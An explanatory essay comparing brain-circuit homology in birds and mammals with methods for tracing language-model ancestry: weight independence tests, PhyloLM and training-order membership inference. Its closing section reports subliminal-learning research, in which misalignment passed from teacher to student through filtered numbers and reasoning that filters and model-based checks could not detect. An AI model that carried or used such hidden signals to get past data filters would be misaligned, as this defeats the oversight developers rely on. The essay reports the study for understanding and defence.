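A neuron's embryonic origin is the set of dividing cells that produced it and the time at which they did so. It is evidence about ancestry only if homologous neurons keep the same origin. This may not hold, because development can change while the trait it produces stays the same, as seems to have happened in the wingless castes of ants.

Connections show what a circuit can do, and natural selection acts on that ability. Similar connections are therefore also the kind of similarity that convergence would be most likely to produce.

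Single-cell sequencing lists the active genes in each of thousands of cells, so researchers can compare cell types without first deciding which brain regions correspond. One has to allow for differences between species and machines in how strongly genes register. Shafer (2019), in *Cross-Species Analysis of Single-Cell Transcriptomic Data*, describes a common solution, the gene specificity index:

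$$s_{g,c}=\frac{g_c}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C}g_k}$$

Here *g* with a subscript is the activity of gene *g* in that cell type, and *C* is the set of all cell types in the sample. Suppose a gene's activity is 9 in one cell type and 1 in each of three others. The average is 3, so the index is 3 in the first type and 1/3 in the rest. If another machine's readings are all twice as high, the index doesn't change. Researchers correlate the indices of a chicken cell type with those of a mouse cell type across many genes. The index depends on which other cell types are in the sample, so leaving out a brain region can change the result.

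Enhancers are stretches of regulatory DNA where transcription factors bind to increase a gene's activity. Each cell type uses characteristic combinations of binding sites, which can last even though the DNA around them changes quickly over evolution. In *Conservation of cis-regulatory codes over half a billion years of evolution*, Ogawa, Liu and colleagues found these combinations conserved in every class of retinal cell across lampreys, fish, birds and mammals. Biologists already accept that those cell classes are homologous, so the finding shows that regulatory DNA can preserve evidence of ancestry for half a billion years.

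### Three studies in *Science*

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies of the pallium together. All three compared chickens with mice, and two of them added a lizard.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tested whether the circuits develop the same way in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected embryos with EdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, to identify neurons formed soon after each injection. In the mouse neocortex, deep-layer neurons form before the input neurons of layer 4, and the integrators of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons formed first, and the last neurons to form ended up outside the sensory circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, neurons for all three stations formed over the same period, regardless of their function.

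The geckos' DVR developed like the chick's, with input neurons first, but their dorsal cortex seemed to produce output neurons first, as the mouse does. This result comes from eight embryos, too few for a statistical test.

The team also sequenced early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. When they sorted both species' cells together by gene expression, inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, formed four mixed clusters. Excitatory neurons, which make up the three stations, formed six clusters, and in four of these more than 85% of the cells came from one species. Only one chick cluster closely resembled any excitatory cluster from the mouse. Its cells came mainly from the mesopallium, and the matching mouse cells came mainly from the deep layers and the area around the claustrum.

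Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits converged. In their simulation, networks grown on the chick's and the mouse's developmental schedules end up with similar spontaneous activity. This shows that different schedules can produce similar results, which would also be true if the circuits were homologous and their schedules had diverged.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' main argument depends on their stated assumption that inherited traits must keep equivalent developmental programs. They support this assumption with earlier work showing that the circuits of the cerebellum form in the same order across several amniotes. But this one example doesn't show that every inherited circuit must keep its developmental schedule. Selection could have preserved the pallial circuit for its function while its development changed. They acknowledge this alternative and say that their methods cannot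 definitively rule out homology.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also fits because those wings are homologous as forelimbs, and both circuits contain inherited inhibitory neurons.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, the preprint of the second study, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) mapped the cell types of the chicken's pallium. They sequenced 91,829 cells from adult chickens, also studied embryos, and used three methods to match the adult cell types to those of mice and green anole lizards. Nearly every inhibitory type had a clear counterpart in the mouse, though not always in the same place. For example, one type that resembles cells in a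 small part of the mouse amygdala was spread across the chicken's entire pallium. Excitatory neurons matched well in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but much less well elsewhere.

Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained computer models on human, mouse or chicken data to predict which cell type uses a given stretch of regulatory DNA. When they ran the human and mouse models on chicken DNA from cells other than neurons, the models predicted the corresponding mammalian cell type almost every time. To check the models, they mutated one enhancer in mouse immune cells, and its activity fell when the mutations hit binding sites the models had predicted to be important. In this study too, excitatory neurons had diverged more than other cells. Mammalian deep-layer neurons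 were most similar to neurons in the bird's mesopallium, and upper-layer neurons to those in its hyperpallium and nidopallium.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Bird region | Match by role in the circuit | Match by embryonic origin | Closest mammalian cells in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpallium | A whole neocortical circuit | Neocortex | Upper layers (Hecker and colleagues) |
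| Mesopallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Claustrum | Deep layers (all three studies) and claustrum (Zaremba and colleagues) |
| Nidopallium | Layers 2 to 4 | Piriform cortex and amygdala | Piriform cortex, for some cell types (Zaremba and colleagues); upper layers (Hecker and colleagues) |
| Arcopallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Amygdala | Both the amygdala and layer 5 output neurons (Zaremba and colleagues) |

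All three studies found that inhibitory neurons are conserved and that most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus have diverged. They also found that the mesopallium resembles the deep layers, which neither Karten's scheme nor a simple match by embryonic origin predicts. The studies are not fully independent, since Fernando García-Moreno helped lead two of them and Ioannis Sarropoulos is an author of two.

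The clearest conflict concerns the nidopallium. Hecker and colleagues match it to the upper layers of the neocortex, which agrees with Karten's view, while Zaremba and colleagues found that some of its cells resemble piriform cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no substantial match in the neocortex for its early-forming neurons. These results can all be correct, because ranking possible matches always puts one first, even when all are poor, and because Rueda-Alaña and colleagues left out later-forming neurons.

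The researchers also disagree about what counts as homology, so the same similarity can count as homology or convergence depending on the definition. The 2024 preprint called the link between the mesopallium and the deep layers a "previously unknown homology". In the *Science* abstract, Zaremba and colleagues say only that the mesopallium's gene expression is "akin to" that of the claustrum and deep layers. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues would call such a match convergent, because they use that term for cells with similar gene expression but different embryonic origins.

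In her dissertation, *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*, Zaremba (2025) concludes that her data largely fail to support homologies based on circuits. The data fit the embryological account better, but she rejects simple one-to-one matches between regions and describes a mosaic of conserved and diverged cell types. A mosaic seems the best reading of the table. The arcopallium alone is a good reason not to accept either account outright, because its neurons resemble both the amygdala that embryologists expect and the output neurons that Karten's view predicts.

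### Why similar gene expression is not enough

A few transcription factors can control a large set of genes, such as those a neuron needs to grow a long fibre. If the common ancestor already had such a set, two lineages could later switch it on in unrelated neurons. Those neurons would then express hundreds of the same genes, even though they had inherited only the set in common. Shafer warns that this phenomenon, called deep homology, may prevent single-cell sequencing from distinguishing homology from homoplasy.

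It also means that genes are not independent evidence. Counting a hundred genes under the same control as a hundred separate matches repeats Galton's problem at the level of genes. Shafer suggests it may be prudent to remove the most strongly correlated genes before sorting cells into types.

Even within a single bird, neurons with different origins appear to become alike. In 2013 Erich Jarvis and co-workers reported similar gene expression in parts of the hyperpallium and nidopallium. According to *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, critics objected to the choice of genes, which included 21 for glutamate receptors, and suggested that the two regions had separately recruited the same developmental programs. Zaremba and colleagues later traced the neurons through development and found that much of the similarity arises late, in cells that started out in different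 parts of the embryo. This convergence is easier within one bird, where all the cells have the same genome, than between a bird and a mammal.

Comparing regulatory DNA doesn't fully solve the problem. If a neuron acquires a new set of transcription factors, it may also start using the enhancers they bind to. The retina shows how similar regulatory DNA can stay in homologous cells. It would also help to know how similar it can become in cells that biologists agree evolved separately.

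### Testing the circuit on the tree

Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, describe a two-step test for whether parts of two nervous systems are homologous. Researchers first show that the structures correspond in detail, then test whether the proposed homology is congruent with a phylogeny built from other evidence.

Acorn worms show why shared genes can't replace the first step. These burrowing marine animals have no brain, only nerve cords and a net of neurons in the skin. Yet their embryos express many of the transcription factors that lay out the vertebrate brain, in almost exactly the same order along the body. The second step can also overturn a plausible match. Insects and vertebrates both have three-part brains, but the earliest branches of the insects' section of the evolutionary tree are tiny animals that live between grains of sediment. Hejnol and Lowe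 conclude that this pattern is inconsistent with a three-part brain inherited from a common ancestor.

The pallium can go through the same procedure, using this tree:

(frog, (mouse, (gecko, chicken)))

The difficulty comes in the first step, because there are several ways to define the trait.

| Trait | Frog | Mouse | Gecko | Chicken | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-station circuit anywhere in the pallium | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
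| Three-station circuit in the dorsal division | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Three-station circuit in the ventral division | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Every definition fits the tree. The first suggests that the amniote ancestor had some such circuit, as Karten argued. The other two suggest that it had one in the dorsal division, and that reptiles and birds acquired another in the DVR after their lineage split from mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues call convergence the more parsimonious explanation, but their reasoning concerns how much development has changed, not how many times the circuit must have appeared. The lack of a known circuit in amphibians doesn't add much support for convergence either, since it is equally consistent with a single origin in the amniote ancestor and with two later origins.

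The gecko results weaken the case for convergence in the dorsal division. If geckos and mice both make output neurons first, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor did too and that the bird lineage changed the order. A comparison of chicks and mice alone would not have shown this.

Wider sampling can therefore distinguish old differences from recent changes in one lineage. Data from crocodiles and turtles could show whether the chick's hyperpallium is unusual, and data from more amphibians and fish could show whether any part of the circuit is older than amniotes. VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* reports that the regulatory DNA team is already extending its comparison to fish, deer, hedgehogs and capybaras. But all living amniotes belong either to the mammal line or to the line of reptiles and birds. These lines split only once, so Felsenstein's method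 would count the comparison between them as one observation, however many species researchers add.

We therefore cannot determine from the evolutionary tree alone whether birds and mammals evolved their advanced sensory circuits independently or inherited them from a common ancestor. Even if the circuits arose separately, both use the same inherited inhibitory neurons. Gould would probably have called this parallelism, and this shared inheritance makes the two circuits weaker evidence that sensory processing requires such a design.

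## Llama 2 and its descendants: detecting inherited weights

The ancestor of a language model can often still be downloaded and examined, unlike the brain of the common ancestor of birds and mammals. In 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models, and other developers have since fine-tuned them for chat, programming and mathematics. Each of these descendants inherited directly from its parent, because its training started from a copy of the parent's weights.

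However, developers don't always say which base model they started from, and what they say is sometimes wrong. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that uses the weights of two models to detect whether they share an origin.

### What counts as independent

The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. Zhu and colleagues treat only the initialization as random, and the data, its order and the training method as fixed. Two models are therefore independent if each started from its own random draw of weights, however they were trained afterwards.

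This is much narrower than what most people mean by "independent". Two models trained on exactly the same text count as independent if their seeds were different. A teacher and a student trained on the teacher's outputs also count as independent if the student started from its own random weights. The test covers only one of the four routes of shared ancestry, which is shared starting weights.

A model described as "distilled" may also have inherited weights from its teacher. One version of the test finds that DistilGPT2, a small model distilled from OpenAI's GPT-2, is related to GPT-2. Distillation alone wouldn't produce that result, but DistilGPT2 also started with some of GPT-2's weights.

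### Matching the hidden units

Llama 2 is a transformer, made up of a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains a small network with a layer of hidden units between its input and output. If we renumber these units and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the block still computes the same function, so the numbering is arbitrary.

Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the numbering of the units. Unit 340 in a fine-tuned copy descends from unit 340 in the parent and usually still resembles that unit more than any other. In two models trained from different random weights, units with the same number correspond only by chance, even if the models learned the same features.

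The test first compares the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one model with those of every hidden unit in the other. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Finally, it measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering, using Spearman's rank correlation:

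$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(i-\pi(i)\bigr)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here *h* is the number of hidden units, and π(*i*) is the index of the unit in the second model that matches unit *i* in the first.

A toy example with four hidden units, each with two incoming weights, shows how this works. All the numbers are invented.

| Unit | Parent | Fine-tuned copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, −1) |
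| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1.1) | (1, 0.2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.1, −0.9) | (−0.9, 0.1) |

Each unit of the parent matches the unit with the same number in the fine-tuned copy, so all the differences are zero and *r* is 1. In the unrelated model, the parent's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match units 2, 3, 4 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 12, so *r* is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

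The unrelated model has learned almost the same four units as the parent. CKA would give the pair a high score because it ignores the order of the units. Zhu and colleagues' test uses only the order, so it correctly finds no sign of inheritance. Biologists reason similarly about birds and bats, whose forelimb bones share an arrangement that flight doesn't require. Two lineages are much less likely to evolve the same arbitrary trait independently than the same useful one.

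### Why the p-value is exact

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. There are 24 ways to match four units to four others. If the models are independent, all 24 are equally likely. Only one of them gives a correlation of 1, so the p-value for the fine-tuned copy is 1/24, or about 0.04. Fifteen of the 24 give a correlation of −0.2 or higher, so the p-value for the unrelated model is 15/24, or about 0.63.

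All orderings of the hidden units in a trained model's layer are equally likely. A standard initialization treats these units alike, so any renumbering of the starting weights was as probable as the one the program drew. The usual training methods also treat the units alike, so renumbering them before training would produce the same trained model with its units renumbered.

This argument doesn't depend on the training data, so two models can't fail the test merely because they learned from the same text. Its assumption is about a training program, so the program's developers can check it by reading the code, whereas Felsenstein's method for comparing species assumes that traits evolve by Brownian motion, which is hard to check. The assumption also has to hold for only one of the two models, so developers can test someone else's model against their own without trusting that person's account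 of it. A training method that set units' learning rates by their index numbers would break the symmetry, but few people have any reason to use one.

Real layers have far too many possible orders to count. Zhu and colleagues instead convert the correlation into

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and look up its probability in the *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom. This is strictly an approximation, but a very close one for large layers. It also shows why the test is so sensitive. A block of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, so a correlation of only 0.05 gives a *t* of about 6 and a p-value of about one in a billion.

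Each block has its own arbitrary numbering, so under the null hypothesis the blocks provide independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues combine the blocks' p-values with Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms. Weak correlations in many blocks together then give strong evidence.

### Results for the Llama models

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with publicly documented origins and the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. In 69 of the 210 possible pairs, the two models share inherited weights. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for the software to represent. For the other 141 pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models.

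| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Common weights? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA 7B | no | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.1 | no | 0.16 |
| Amber | no | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

A model's name is a poor guide to its ancestry. Llama 2 didn't inherit its weights from the original LLaMA, although Meta made both. The developers of the chat model Vicuna fine-tuned version 1.1 from the original LLaMA and version 1.5 from Llama 2. If both versions of Vicuna showed the same unusual behavior, it might come from the developers' fine-tuning data or from text that both base models were trained on, but it couldn't come from weights inherited from a common ancestor.

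Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama, was the hardest case for the test. Its training after Llama 2 covered another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. The numbering of the hidden units inherited from Llama 2 was still easy to detect.

The test also confirmed the origin of Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Its weights matched those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, again with a p-value too small to represent. Meta's own later model, Llama 3.1 70B, did not match Llama 2, with a p-value of 0.57.

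Comparing outputs would have been much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the original LLaMA or Amber did, although it is the only one of the three descended from Llama 2. Fine-tuning on code had evidently changed its behaviour more than the numbering of its units.

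### Inheritance of parts

A developer can also make a small model from a large one by pruning it, or removing some of its blocks or units. The two models then have different numbers of units, so there is no common numbering to compare. Zhu and colleagues developed another version of the test for such cases. Each hidden unit in a Llama block has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". This version matches the two models' units once by their gate activity and once by their up activity, then measures whether the two matchings agree. In related models, both should pair each unit with its counterpart.

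Meta had said it pruned two Llama 3.2 models from Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which blocks Meta kept. All 28 blocks of the 3-billion-parameter model matched blocks of the larger one, in the same order. Only blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the original 32 had no match, so Meta had apparently removed every sixth block from 11 to 29. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the test found a source for 13 of the 16 blocks. The hidden units kept in the first block of the 3-billion-parameter model came from all over the original layer.

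Some models inherit only certain parts from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines parts of Mistral 7B with components of a different architecture. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models one set of weights at a time. They found strong matches in the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and in some of the attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. The gate and up weights in the first block did not match (p-values of 0.52 and 0.72). As with Lankester's hearts, it is more useful to ask which parts of the two models are homologous than whether the whole models are.

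The second version is also more robust to attempts to disguise a model's origin. But its p-values are no longer exact, because the two matchings could agree without any inheritance if two models separately learned the same units. Zhu and colleagues found no sign of this among their 141 independent pairs, whose p-values were again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two copies of OLMo, an openly documented language model, on the same dataset with different seeds and data orders. They compared the copies at four points during training, using four tests. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which isn't surprising for that many comparisons. But it came from the second version of the test, whose p-values fell steadily during training, from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. This may well be chance, and Zhu and colleagues see little difference between the four points.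 However, convergence would produce the same pattern, and the comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a full training run, so it would be worth repeating with fully trained models.

Neither version distinguishes a parent-child pair from two siblings. Drawing a family tree therefore requires further evidence about which model came first.

### PhyloLM: a tree from outputs

Companies keep the weights of many models secret, so outsiders can't use these tests on them. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used methods from population genetics to try to reconstruct the relationships between models from their outputs.

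Geneticists describe a population by the frequency of each allele, or variant of a gene. Yax and colleagues treat a language model as a population, a prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as alleles. If a model continues a prompt with "vote" 80% of the time, the allele "vote" has a frequency of 0.8 in that model.

Yax and colleagues used short fragments of mathematical web pages and computer code as prompts. A useful prompt leaves room for some disagreement. Nearly every model would complete "May the force be with" with "you", so its completions can't show how models are related. They used 128 prompts and sampled each model 32 times on each one. Because tokenizers split words differently, they compared the first four characters of each answer instead of the first token.

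They then calculated the similarity of two models as

$$S(P_1,P_2)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\Bigl(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2\Bigr)}}$$

where *P*(*a* | *g*) is how often a model gives answer *a* to prompt *g*. Suppose there is only one prompt, with two possible answers. One model gives them 80% and 20% of the time, and the other 60% and 40%. The numerator is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, the denominator is the square root of 0.68 × 0.52, or about 0.59, and *S* is about 0.94. Two models with identical frequencies have a similarity of 1, and two that never give the same answer have a similarity of 0. The distance between them is −log *S*, which is about 0.06 in this example.

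To turn the distances into a tree, Yax and colleagues used neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. It works from distances between whole models, whereas parsimony counts changes in individual traits. Simply joining the closest pair first can go wrong when some models have changed much more than others. Suppose developers made A and B from one base model and C and D from another, and fine-tuned B and D far more heavily than A and C. The distances might be:

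| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | – | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | – | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | – |

A is closest to C, which is not its sibling. Neighbour joining corrects for this by calculating, for each pair among *n* models,

$$Q(i,j)=(n-2)\,d(i,j)-\sum_k d(i,k)-\sum_k d(j,k)$$

and joining the pair with the lowest value. A's distances add up to 14, as do C's, and B's add up to 20. So *Q* is 10 − 14 − 20 = −24 for A and B, but 6 − 14 − 14 = −22 for A and C. The method therefore joins A to B (C and D tie with them, so starting there gives the same tree). It replaces the pair with a single new point, recalculates the distances and repeats. This finds the right tree if the distances add up along its branches. Nothing guarantees that distances between models' outputs do.

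### How well PhyloLM recovers known families

Yax and colleagues first tested PhyloLM on five models descended from Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their origins. It recovered the true tree with the mathematical prompts, but with the code prompts it recovered the right branches and put the root in the wrong place. The method produces an unrooted tree, and the root has to be chosen afterwards, so Yax and colleagues left their larger trees unrooted.

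They then compared 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, and Llama models also grouped by version and size. Closed chat models were harder to compare because their interfaces add hidden text to each prompt, so the models do not receive the same input. The method also misplaces base models whose descendants are in the sample. It puts every model at the tip of a branch, but Mistral 7B, for example, belongs at a fork. Biologists rarely have this problem because common ancestors are usually extinct.

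PhyloLM separated the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families less clearly. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The base models in these families did not inherit weights from one another. PhyloLM placed them near each other because they behaved alike, and that similarity probably came from training on much of the same text.

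PhyloLM's distances also help predict how well models do on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When Yax and colleagues predicted the scores of model families they had left out of the fitting, the correlation with the true scores averaged 0.68. PhyloLM can therefore be used to estimate a model's abilities with little computation. But this result is also a reason for caution when using the distances to trace ancestry, because two models may be close partly because they are about equally capable.

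### Ancestry from the order of the training data

Outputs can provide much better evidence of ancestry if they contain traces of something as arbitrary as the numbering of hidden units. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which a base model was trained on its data. Developers normally randomize this order, and models tend to retain slightly more of the data from late in training than from early on. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain, and traces of the data order similarly remain after further training.

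The test requires a list of the base model's training examples in training order. It calculates the Spearman correlation between the examples' positions in that order and the probabilities the suspected descendant assigns to them. If the two models are unrelated, the order is a random shuffle that is independent of those probabilities. Every other order was equally likely, so the p-value is exact for much the same reason as in the test on weights.

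Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise by dividing each probability by the probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same text. The correlations are still small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

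They tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from OLMo and from Pythia, a family of models made for research. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of them. Three small Pythia descendants showed little or no sign of their origin. All three had also become much worse than their base models at predicting the original training text, so fine-tuning may have erased the traces. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a model is independent.

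Training on the same data did not cause false matches. The Pythia developers trained one set of models on the Pile, a text collection, and another on a deduplicated copy. The 6.9-billion-parameter model from the first set showed almost no correlation with the training order of its counterpart from the second.

The same experiments suggest that one widely used model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, is mislabeled. According to its documentation, it was trained on the deduplicated copy of the Pile. Its outputs showed no significant correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91), but a clear one with the order of the full Pile (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

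The main obstacle is that few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since they estimated in May 2025 that testing a model through a commercial service would take about $179 worth of queries.

Their null hypothesis, which also differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, is that the second model is independent of the first model's whole training run, including the random order of its data. A student that learned from a teacher's outputs would not be independent in this sense, even if it started from its own random weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found faint traces of the training order in model-generated text, so a student might conceivably pick them up. A match shows that one training run influenced another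 model, but not how.

### The circularity of trees built from similarity

If several chat models give the same odd answer to a question, a tree built from their outputs can't show whether they inherited it from a common ancestor. Such a tree puts models on one branch because their outputs are similar, so using the branch to explain the similarity is circular.

Kuditipudi and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. They used an earlier method to compare the outputs of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with those of several others.

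| Compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A version fine-tuned on software documentation | descendant | 0.771 |
| The Pythia model trained without duplicates | separate training run on similar data | 0.798 |
| Models from other families | separate training runs | 0.49 to 0.65 |

The model from a separate training run was more similar to Pythia than Pythia's own descendant was. The earlier method, which tests whether models are related by comparing them with models from other families, would have given a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separately trained models, a false positive.

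Biologists also infer trees from similarities, but they test each trait on a tree built from other traits, as they did with wings. Someone studying models could similarly build a tree from answers to mathematical prompts and use it to study how models answer medical questions. This helps, but less than in biology, where traits such as wings and milk evolved under different pressures, so a false resemblance in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Two models trained on the same web pages may resemble each other on almost any prompt, in which case adding more prompts would only increase confidence in the wrong tree.

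Shared training data could itself count as a kind of ancestry, in which case PhyloLM's placement of OPT and Pythia close together was correct. Yax and colleagues allow for this when they say that their clusters show how models evolved "or at least their training similarity". On that reading, PhyloLM detects a mixture of shared weights, shared data and similar ability, and can't measure how much each contributed. Its results can suggest which models may be related, but can't establish that a trait is homologous.

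| Method | What it requires | Result for two models trained separately on the same data | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' main test | Both models' weights | No match | Inherited weights |
| PhyloLM | Answers to short prompts | May look closely related | Similar outputs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' test | Ordered training data of one model, answers from the other | No match | Influence of one training run on the other model |

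To find out whether models inherited a trait through their weights, we need a family tree that isn't based on similar behaviour. Developers' records can provide one, but it is better to test the weights too, in case the records are wrong.

Even a correct tree doesn't show when a trait appeared. If Vicuna 1.5 and Llemma have the same odd habit, the next step is to look for it in Llama 2. Finding it there would be good evidence that both inherited it, though later training could have removed it and put it back. If Llama 2 doesn't have the habit, the two models may have acquired it independently or from the same data or the same teacher, and testing their weights can't distinguish these possibilities.

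## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through a model's outputs

Models can also acquire traits from a teacher through distillation, which developers often use because it is a cheap way to make a small model behave like a large one. They usually filter the teacher's outputs first to remove anything they don't want the student to learn.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such filtering can fail. In their experiments, students acquired traits from outputs with no apparent connection to those traits. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

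### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues make the teacher by instructing a model to love owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers, which it does with completions such as "(285, 574, 384, …)". A filter discards every completion that isn't a plain list of numbers in a strict format. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining numbers.

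The researchers then ask the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" Students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release on the *Nature* version of the paper, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A "preference" here means only that the model names that animal or tree more often.

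For comparison, the figure is 12% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. This control is necessary because fine-tuning on thousands of lists of numbers could change a model's answers about animals, whatever the source of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also compared the students with the model before any fine-tuning.

The effect extends beyond numbers and harmless traits. Students also acquired preferences from computer code written by the teacher. In another version, students became misaligned when trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The version closest to commercial practice used chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct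 answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of the aligned teachers did not.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed any signs of the traits. They read many examples and found none. Language models instructed to look for the traits couldn't detect them reliably, and neither could a model that was given the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. If the numbers had contained an ordinary clue about owls, at least one of these checks would probably have found it.

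### Failures between base models

The same numbers usually had no effect on a student whose base model differed from the teacher's, which is the most interesting result for questions of ancestry. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most pairings of different GPT models also showed no effect.

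The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Outsiders can't check this with the tests that worked on Llama 2, because OpenAI keeps the weights secret. The abstract of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature*, says more cautiously that the effect requires "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models", and two models could match in behaviour without a common ancestor.

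### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

The proof is short when the student's error is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table showing how much each output on the student's training inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then change by about *J*Δ. The student starts without this change, so *J*Δ is its error, and its first step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

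$$(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta)\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to its outputs on those inputs, in which case the student has nothing to learn from them. The argument does not depend on what the inputs are about, so in principle lists of numbers work as well as questions about owls.

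In an invented example, a model has two weights. Changing them by *a* and *b* near the starting point changes its owl score by 2*a* + *b* and its number output by *a* − *b*.

| Model | Change in weights | Change in number output | Change in owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on owls | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Student with the same starting weights, trained on numbers | (0.05, −0.05) | +0.1 | +0.05 |
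| Student with different starting weights, trained on numbers | (0.05, −0.05) | +0.1 | −0.05 |

The first student learns only to match the teacher's number output, but its owl score also rises because both depend on the same weights. The second student's owl score depends on the weights differently, as *a* + 2*b*. This student learns the numbers equally well, but its owl score falls.

A third student with another set of starting weights might have gained the preference. Transfer depends on whether a stronger preference for owls would change the teacher's and student's numbers in similar ways. Identical starting weights guarantee this, at least for the first training step, but two models could also have learned similar links between owls and numbers separately, or from the same text. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect transfer between copies of one model, but doesn't rule it out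 between unrelated models.

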